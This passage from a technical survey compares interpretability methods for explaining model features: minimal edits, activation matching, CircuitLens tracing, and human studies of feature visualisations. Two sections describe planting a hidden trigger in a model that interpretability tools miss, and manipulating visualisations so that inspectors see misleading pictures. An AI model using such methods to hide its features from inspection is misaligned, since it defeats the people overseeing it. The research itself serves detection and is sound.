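4. Try a smaller share if one of them gets the desired label, and a larger share if none does. Test four shares in all.
5. If every version has failed, keep the three that came closest and repeat, for up to three rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested this on classifiers built from RoBERTa. The desired label was always the classifier's second choice.

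| Task | Predictions changed | Average share of words edited |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts (six topics) | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading questions (multiple choice) | 91.5% | 33.1% |

An untrained T5 had to change 36% of a film review's words, compared with 17.3% for the trained editor. But even 17.3% of a 200-word review is about 35 words, which is a lot to read as an explanation. The edited texts were about as fluent as the originals, measured by how well T5 could predict the words. T5 also wrote the edits, so this measure may overstate their fluency.

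MiCE made a much shorter edit to a review that praised a film's acting and characters and ended with "7/10". It changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. Among the 902 reviews for which MiCE changed at most 5% of the words, ratings were among the words it edited most disproportionately. This is good evidence that the classifier can rely on a rating and ignore the rest of the review. It doesn't show how often that happens, because selecting the shortest edits favours reviews in which one word decides the outcome.

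The edits are also not strictly minimal. In the letter to Ann, MiCE changed "Our town is small" to "Our house is small", which probably had nothing to do with the answer. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough, and that a search guaranteeing the smallest edit would take too much computation. Undoing each replacement separately would catch the simplest cases of unnecessary changes.

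A single text can have several small edits, in different places, that are each enough to change the model's output. A reader who sees only one of them may think it is the only explanation. For 76 reviews that people had also edited, the people changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. Some difference is expected, because the people were trying to reverse the review's real meaning.

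### The smallest change and the largest activation

MiCE changes a classifier's label, but the same idea works for a feature inside a model. With the prefix $p$ and suffix $s$ fixed, the search would look for

$$\arg\min_z\; d(z,z_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(p,z,s)\le c,$$

where $d$ counts the changed words and $c$ is the activation below which the feature counts as inactive. Context-conditioned maximisation limits which words can change and makes the activation as high as possible. Minimal editing sets a target for the activation and makes the change as small as possible. It has no reason to go on once it reaches the target, so it doesn't drift towards the feature's favourite text.

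Like the downward search described earlier, a minimal edit tests whether the original response depended on particular words, but it only has to reach the threshold, not the lowest possible activation. It handles redundancy better than testing one word at a time, because if either of two words is enough to activate the feature, the edit has to change both.

The difficulty is choosing the threshold $c$. A classifier has a natural threshold, the point at which its label changes. A sparse autoencoder latent has one at zero, but many responses fall a long way without reaching zero, so the smallest edit may depend on where the researcher sets $c$.

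### Texts that produce the same activation

A third approach, *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), takes the list of activations that a text produced at one place in a model and looks for other texts that produce nearly the same list. The list encodes what these texts have in common, but not the details that differ between them. For example, if it encodes only that the subject is John, "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" will produce the same list.

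In symbols, if $\hat h$ is the original list and $h(x)$ is the list for another text $x$, the search looks for members of the set

$$\{x : D(h(x),\hat h)\le\epsilon\},$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. There are too many possible texts to check them all, so Huang and colleagues train a second model, the decoder, to reconstruct texts from their activations. They then add noise to $\hat h$ and let the decoder write many texts with more randomness than usual. Finally, they run each text through the original model and measure the distance.

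The last step guarantees that every accepted text is a real match, but the decoder may still miss some kinds of match. If the decoder never writes sentences about Mary, the researcher may conclude that the activation encodes "John" when it only encodes that the subject is a person. Huang and colleagues therefore also wrote counterexamples by hand and checked that they fell outside the set.

One of their tests used GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They studied the model's attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For one head and a sentence that should end in "Justin", all the matching texts also had Justin as the recipient, so the head seems to carry the recipient's name. Earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion about this head with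 several purpose-built experiments. The two approaches gave different results for only 3 of the 26 heads in the circuit.

Matching can also reveal information that a model leaves out. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to add three-digit numbers, which it did correctly 98% of the time. Just before the first digit of the answer, the matching sums shared their hundreds digits and whether the tens digits added up to at least ten. The ones digits did not consistently matter. But in a sum such as 362 + 438, the ones digits do affect the first digit, because they carry into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds. This gap accounted for all of the model's mistakes with the first digit. There is no particular reason to expect that a search for the sum that most activates a feature would have exposed it.

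Huang and colleagues chose the threshold $\epsilon$ by judgement, varying it until they could read coherent concepts from the matches, which makes it easier to find a tidy interpretation. For the addition model, they tested their interpretation by replacing activations with those from other sums, and the predictions changed as the interpretation implied.

### Why a match is not a maximum

Suppose a model's state at the readout position is a list of only two numbers, and the first is the feature of interest. The values below are invented. The distance is the Euclidean distance between the two lists, divided by the magnitude of the original. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for this measure.

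| Text | Feature | Other number | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Close match | 5.8 | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| Same feature activation only | 6.0 | −3.0 | 0.79 |
| Strongest text | 14.0 | −3.0 | 1.49 |

The strongest text fails as a match because it activates the feature more than the original does. The third text activates the feature exactly as much as the original, but it also fails because it leaves the model in a different state. Matching shows which changes to the text leave the model's state the same, whereas maximising shows what would strengthen one chosen response.

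The two searches are nevertheless closely related, as the expansion of the squared distance makes clear:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert\hat h\rVert^2-2\,\hat h^{\top}h .$$

If all the lists have the same magnitude, the closest match is the text with the largest $\hat h^{\top}h$, so matching amounts to maximising along the direction of the original activations. But the original text already reaches the maximum, so the search can only find other texts that come near it.

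De Schamphelaere and colleagues use this relationship. They trained their text writer on an even mixture of activations from real text and sparse autoencoder directions, and scored both in the same way. When they evaluated matches, they first subtracted the average activation over a corpus, because all activations share a large common component that makes unrelated texts look similar. Without this correction, a score can overstate how good a match is.

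Another of their experiments shows that matching texts can miss a detail. They modified a model so that a trigger in the prompt made it produce certain words, then had the trained writer produce texts matching the direction that detected the trigger. When the trigger was a theme such as "Norway" or "violin", 69% of the texts named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code. A researcher reading the texts for a code would not have known that a particular number mattered.

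### Matching in larger models

*InverseScope* replaces the fixed threshold with a weighting. It samples texts from

$$P(x;\hat h)\propto k\!\left(\frac{D(h(x),\hat h)}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $k$ is a function that falls as the distance grows. The researcher can then test a guess about what the activation encodes by counting how many sampled texts share the property with the original. For an activation from "John is a doctor", sentences such as "Mary is a doctor" would suggest that it encodes the profession and not the name.

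The generator is GPT-2 Small with extra layers that feed in the target activation. On average across GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, 3.5% of its texts fell outside the threshold for matching the target, compared with 10.2% for *InversionView*. For the hardest head, the share was 31.7%, compared with 60.5%.

*InverseScope* also applies the method to translation prompts, which give Gemma 2 2B a few pairs of words and then a new word to translate. In the outputs of the first 13 attention layers, the matches consistently preserved neither the task nor the new word. They then began to preserve the task, such as translating English into French, and about three layers later they also began to preserve the new word. This may explain why earlier researchers who copied activations between prompts found that only a narrow range of layers transferred the task without also transferring a particular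 answer.

The 2025 version of *InverseScope* worked on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but reliably only for texts of a few dozen tokens. The ICML 2026 version extends the method to models with 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike those in training.

In the 2025 experiments, the generator learned from the inputs of a single task, which were often built from templates. If every training sentence is about one person giving something to another, every sampled text will be too, whether or not the activation encodes giving. A high rate of agreement is informative only if random sentences from the same task agree much less often.

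Even a perfect match doesn't show how the original text produced the activation, because another text may produce the same activation through a different computation. Shu (2026) makes this objection in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* and proposes tracing the activation back through the model's computation on the original text. For text, the result is a list of numbers at each token instead of an alternative sentence. In a small test on GPT-2 Small, informative words stood out more than random ones, but Shu reports this for the layer where the effect was largest, so the typical effect may be smaller.

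### Tracing a response back to earlier words

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) leaves the original text unchanged and traces a feature's activation through the model. Its method, CircuitLens, studies latents from transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what one part of a layer does instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. This lets CircuitLens split a latent's activation into contributions from earlier components.

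Suppose that the latent is active at token $t$. The contribution of an earlier token $j$ through one attention head is

$$c_j=A_{tj}\,\bigl(w^{\top}M r_j\bigr),$$

where $A_{tj}$ is the share of the head's attention at $t$ that goes to token $j$, $r_j$ is the list of activations at $j$, $M$ describes what the head copies, and $w$ holds the latent's weights. CircuitLens calculates this for every head and token, keeps only the unusually large contributions, and hides the rest of the text.

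A latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B shows why this helps. It was active on many different nouns with no obvious theme, but the tokens that contributed most to its activation were words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The latent therefore seems to respond to things the text has already mentioned or marked as definite. Latents are usually described by the tokens where they are active, and such a description would focus on the nouns here and easily miss the pattern.

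CircuitLens also measures how a latent affects the text the model writes next, which no other method in this section does. It lets the model write 15 more tokens and calculates how much the latent contributed to the score of each. For example, one latent in layer 21 is active on "on" and on certain verbs. These activations alone suggest little about its main effect, which is to make the model continue with phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on".

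A feature can be active for different reasons in different texts, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues group texts by the heads and latents that contributed. Latents had an average of 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and 2.8 in layer 12. To explain one text, a researcher could check which group it belongs to and read only the examples from that group. This would avoid some confusion when a polysemantic feature's strongest examples all come from a different group.

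In the evaluation, a language model described each latent from the isolated patterns. A description is clear if another model can use it to write texts that activate the latent. On the same corpus, the full version of CircuitLens scored 0.26 for clarity in layer 12 and 0.56 in layer 21, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 and 0.39 for a method that uses only the strongest examples. Purity, which falls when a latent also responds strongly to things outside the description, was slightly lower in both layers. The descriptions are better overall, but most of those in layer 12 are still poor.

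These scores evaluate descriptions of latents over many texts, but they don't test whether the tokens that CircuitLens keeps in one text are the ones the response depended on. There is some reason to doubt this, because the formula treats attention shares as fixed. Suppose a head at "cheque" gives half its attention to "bank" and adds 3.0 to a latent. If the head attends to "bank" only because "deposit" came before "cheque", removing "deposit" might cut that share from a half to a tenth and the contribution from 3.0 to 0.6. The formula would attribute none of this change to "deposit". Replacing the word and running the model again, as in the token-by-token test of Thompson and colleagues, would reveal the effect.

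### Four methods on "She walked to the bank"

No published experiment seems to run all four methods on the same sentence and feature, so all the results in the table are illustrative. They are for the sentence "She walked to the bank to deposit the cheque" and the latent for dealings with banks, which has an activation of 6.0 at "cheque". CircuitLens would need a comparable latent from a transcoder.

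| Method | Illustrative result | Access | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-conditioned maximisation | "teller" instead of "bank" raises the latent to 7.5 | The latent's activation, plus gradients for longer spans | One run per word in the vocabulary for a single free word |
| Minimal editing, with a threshold of 3 | "river" instead of "bank" lowers the latent to 2.8 | The activation, gradients and a trained editor | Up to 420 runs per text with MiCE's settings, after training |
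| Matching | "He stopped at the bank to pay in the cheque" | The full list of activations and a trained decoder | Up to a day of training on four graphics cards for *InverseScope*, then a run for each sampled text |
| CircuitLens | "bank" and "deposit" contributed most, and the latent made "into her account" more likely | The model's weights, its attention and a transcoder | One run to trace the input, then a forward and a backward pass for each generated token |

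"Teller" may excite the latent through a different path than "bank" did, a familiar objection to activation maximisation. The minimal edit is closer to the original response, but it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5 instead of 3, replacing "bank" with "river" would not have lowered the latent enough, and the search might have replaced "deposit" with "burn", lowering it to 2.0. The explanation would then point to "deposit" instead of "bank", although the model and the sentence are the same.

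The matching sentence keeps the bank and the cheque and drops "She" and "walked". This doesn't show that the latent depends on "bank", because the match covers the model's whole state at "cheque", and other features there may carry the word even if this latent doesn't depend on it. Matching the latent alone doesn't solve the problem, because many unrelated texts could also give it an activation of about 6.0. Matching is therefore better suited to questions about a whole state than about one feature.

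CircuitLens is the only one of the four that analyses the original sentence without changing it or looking for another. Where a transcoder is available, it is a sensible first step because it can help the researcher choose which words to free. In this example it would pick out "bank" and "deposit", and the researcher could test both by replacing them before searching for anything stronger.

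## Whether global visualisations explain particular inputs

Neuronpedia provides strongly activating examples and a short description for many latents, so a researcher explaining one sentence might reasonably start there. Searching within the sentence is useful only if it adds something to that global account. The most careful tests of how much global accounts help people with particular inputs were done on image networks.

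### Two tests with photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict how feature maps in GoogLeNet would respond to new photographs. A feature map is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated the feature map very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. To help them, they were also shown nine pictures from each end of the feature map's activation range, which were either real photographs or synthetic pictures made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

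The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% of the time with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider (72% against 91%), and people who knew image networks well did no better than the others. When the only help was a single strongly activating picture, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs.

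So people can learn something about new inputs from a global picture, though less than from ordinary photographs. The comparison arguably favoured the photographs, because the test pictures were also photographs from the extremes of the range. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain behaviour on natural inputs, which seems right. But participants only had to choose which photograph activated the feature map, not identify what in the photograph was responsible.

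*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to that second question. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch covering a different region. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers, with 50 crowdworkers in each of the five main conditions.

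| Help given | Choosing between photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between patches (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Natural photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Synthetic pictures raised people's accuracy by about seven points over working without help. Two simple rules did nearly as well as people with the pictures, scoring 63% each. One was to keep the main object visible, and the other was to cover the region with the least variation. The two researchers who designed the task scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

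Some of the difficulty may come from the patches, whose fixed size meant they covered the important part of a picture only roughly. Accuracy tended to rise when the effects of the two patches differed more. But the photographs were among those that activated each unit most, where a global visualisation should be most relevant. A photograph that activates a unit moderately, perhaps for a secondary reason, would be a harder test. The human test of feature accentuation used less typical pictures of this kind, and the local explanation did slightly better.

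The 60% score without help is also relevant to text, because an explanation of a sentence has to improve on what readers would guess without it. Most readers would guess that "cheque" matters more than "to" in the "bank" sentence without knowing anything about the latent.

### One neuron, several meanings

For text, the usual global account is a list of the examples in a corpus that produce the strongest activations. These examples can share a clear pattern and still mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, measured at the marker that opens each text.

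| Corpus | What the printed examples have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Somebody takes out an object |

Other neurons behaved similarly. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. Annotators also found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern in a direction's strongest examples is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

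Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the strongest examples differ from one corpus to another. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so ten sentences at its edge often resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Finally, people see patterns too readily, and some annotators found nearly three times as many per set as others.

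Unusual sentences add to the confusion because the same few can be top examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 of the layer's 768 neurons. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions made up 48% of all top examples, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, and 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. Some global patterns therefore exist, but most trends found in one corpus did not appear in all the others.

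Fixing the context may avoid the illusion. Suppose neuron 221 responds to the question "What does this song mean?", and replacing "song" with "lyric" raises its activation. That result holds for this question regardless of what Wikipedia or a novel contains, so the researcher doesn't need to decide whether the neuron is about songs or dates.

But the claim is also much narrower, and generalising from it brings the illusion back. One sentence is a far smaller sample than a corpus, and its one-word variants probably all lie close together in the model's activation space, so they could easily show a trend that exists only in that region.

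Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and that remedy works here too. If "teller" also beats "bank" in nearly every sentence of a set drawn from news reports, novels and web forums, the local result supports a global claim.

Local tests can also improve global accounts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the passages that activate a latent most strongly often contain extra phrases that hide what activated it, and describes a method that prunes them. The resulting descriptions captured more of the relevant examples, but with lower precision.

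### How much a maximum can tell us

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested whether GoogLeNet processes feature visualisations the same way as the photographs they are supposed to explain. For units that each respond to one class of object, it compared, layer by layer, the activations for visualisations with those for photographs of the same class. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of unrelated things. The similarity increased only in the last third.

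This is a serious problem if the picture is meant to explain how the network recognises cats, but less so if it only has to suggest a hypothesis about what a unit responds to, which a researcher can then test on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualisations to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them.

They also proved a more general limit. Suppose we know the inputs that give a feature its highest and lowest activations, and the two activations themselves. Without further assumptions about the feature, the best guaranteed prediction for any other input is the midpoint, which can be wrong by as much as

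$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

If the "bank" latent ranges from 0 to 14 over all texts, the prediction for a new sentence is 7, which could be wrong by as much as 7. Knowing which text activates the latent most strongly doesn't reduce this maximum error. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions whose output never falls when an input rises.

The proof concerns the worst case, so people can still learn something from a maximum, as the participants who scored 82% with synthetic pictures evidently did. But the proof implies that their success depended on how those particular features behave, and someone has to check this separately for each kind of feature.

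The same limit applies when the prefix and suffix are fixed, but the range is smaller. If the replacements for "bank" give activations from 2.0 to 7.5 (again invented), guessing the midpoint, 4.75, is wrong by at most 2.75. With only one free word, no prediction is needed, because an exhaustive search has already measured every replacement. The full list of activations is a better explanation than the maximum alone.

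### When someone makes the picture misleading

Someone who controls a network can make its visualisations wrong. Geirhos and colleagues altered GoogLeNet so that its visualisations showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. In one test, they changed the visualisations of an entire layer while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An inspector could notice the parts they added to the network.

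In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (NeurIPS 2025), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues got similar results without adding any parts. In their main example, a weapon detector wrongly treated assault rifles as harmless. The visualisation of its rifle feature originally showed a rifle. After the manipulation, it showed a penguin, although the feature still distinguished rifles from other objects perfectly.

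They suggest a simple defence, looking at the photographs that most activate the feature. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the 100 strongest photographs were the same before and after the manipulation. For a second feature, in another network, about 72 were the same. (These counts follow from their reported overlap scores of 0.84 and 0.56.) The defence isn't complete, since Geirhos and colleagues point to other work that manipulated natural examples too.

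Both manipulations rely on the network treating optimised pictures differently from photographs. A search that changes one word of an ordinary sentence mostly tests other fairly ordinary sentences, so these manipulations may work less well against it. A search over a long free span with no fluency penalty would lose most of that protection. Neither study tested text.

### What a latent responds to and what it does

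Even a perfect account of what activates a latent leaves out how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Strengthening it makes the model write more about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

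They compared three ways of describing features in four language models. The usual way summarises the strongest corpus examples. The other two look at the output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens,

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where $v$ is the direction, $W_U$ is the matrix, and $w$ contains a score for every token. The other strengthens the feature on 32 random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns each set of evidence into a description.

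The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model under study generated text, and a judge had to identify which of three sets of texts resulted. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

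Descriptions from corpus examples generally did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions generally did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 points. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared corpus-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, one description was broader than the other or the two covered different but compatible aspects.

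Their output test is noisy, as they acknowledge, and it measures what happens when a feature is much stronger than usual. Still, the basic point doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it applies equally to a search in a fixed context. In the unfinished sentence "The two supermarkets entered a bidding", replacing "supermarkets" with "banks" might activate the business feature more strongly, but this wouldn't show that the feature makes "war" more likely to come next. The researcher would have to weaken the feature in the original sentence and see which continuations become less likely.

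### Where each kind of explanation does better

| | Global maximisation | Context-conditioned maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any text in principle, but mainly the strongest triggers | One span in one text |
| Rare triggers | Can find them anywhere | Finds only those that work in that span |
| Faithfulness to the case | Weak if the actual response was moderate or had an unusual cause | Better, especially with a downward search |
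| Cost | One set of searches per feature, reusable for every text | A new search for each text and span |
| Risk of overgeneralising | Treating the strongest trigger as the typical one | Treating one sentence as typical of the feature |

Global maximisation covers less than it seems to. Borowski and colleagues point out that a visualisation can miss a pattern that produces, say, 70% of the highest activation, and that pattern may be the one causing the response under study.

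Global search has a clearer advantage with rare triggers, because the original text doesn't restrict it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show how much a corpus can miss. They took latents from Gemma 2 2B that had never been active in Neuronpedia's examples and tested them on texts built from the output-based evidence. These texts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in another part of the layers. About three quarters of the activated latents needed only one token after the marker that opens a text. Such a short text shows that a latent can be active, but provides little evidence of what it does in a normal sentence.

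Short fixed contexts can help here too. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a method that puts candidate tokens into short templates and measures how strongly each one activates a latent. For one latent, this revealed words for location in several languages, including Italian, Arabic and Thai, that were missing from the available Neuronpedia examples. For another, it found "endforeach", a PHP keyword. The paper notes that the tokens may well occur in the underlying corpus, so the comparison is with the examples a researcher would see, not with a full corpus search. The templates are chosen for convenience, whereas context-conditioned maximisation would use the sentence that needs explaining.

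The compute required depends on whether a researcher has more features or more texts. The result of a global search applies to every later text, but a local search has to be repeated for each one. At 1,000 runs a second, trying 50,000 words in one position in each of 1,000 sentences would take about 14 hours. However, each run produces the activations of every feature, so the same runs can find the best replacement word for thousands of features at once. Searches over longer spans cannot share runs this way because the gradient guides each search towards a single feature.

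### A direct comparison on text

A researcher could adapt the photograph experiments to compare the two kinds of explanation on text. They could choose 100 latents and, for each, one sentence that activates it strongly and one that activates it moderately. The moderate sentences matter most because global and local explanations are more likely to differ on them. The sentences should come from several corpora, to guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

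Each participant would see one kind of help:

- no explanation
- the strongest corpus examples
- the strongest optimised texts
- the replacements that raise and lower the activation most in the sentence itself
- random fluent replacements in the sentence, with their activations

The last condition matters because any explanation that uses the original sentence has a built-in advantage. If random replacements help as much, the benefit comes from measuring activations in context, and the search for a maximum adds nothing.

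Participants would then answer two kinds of question. In the first, they would see two new edits to the sentence and choose the one that lowers the activation more, as with the patches on the photographs. The edits must not reuse any replacement from the explanation. In the second, they would see two unrelated sentences and choose the one that activates the latent more, as in the experiment of Borowski and colleagues. Local explanations would probably do better on the first question and global ones on the second. If global explanations did better on both, there would be little reason to run a new search for every sentence.

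The experiment would need about 1,300 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 67% to 72%. The real number would be higher because answers about the same latent are not fully independent. For comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues collected 900 main answers per condition from crowdworkers. A language model could answer many more questions cheaply, but its training might already have covered how such latents tend to behave, and its scores would not show whether people find the explanations useful.
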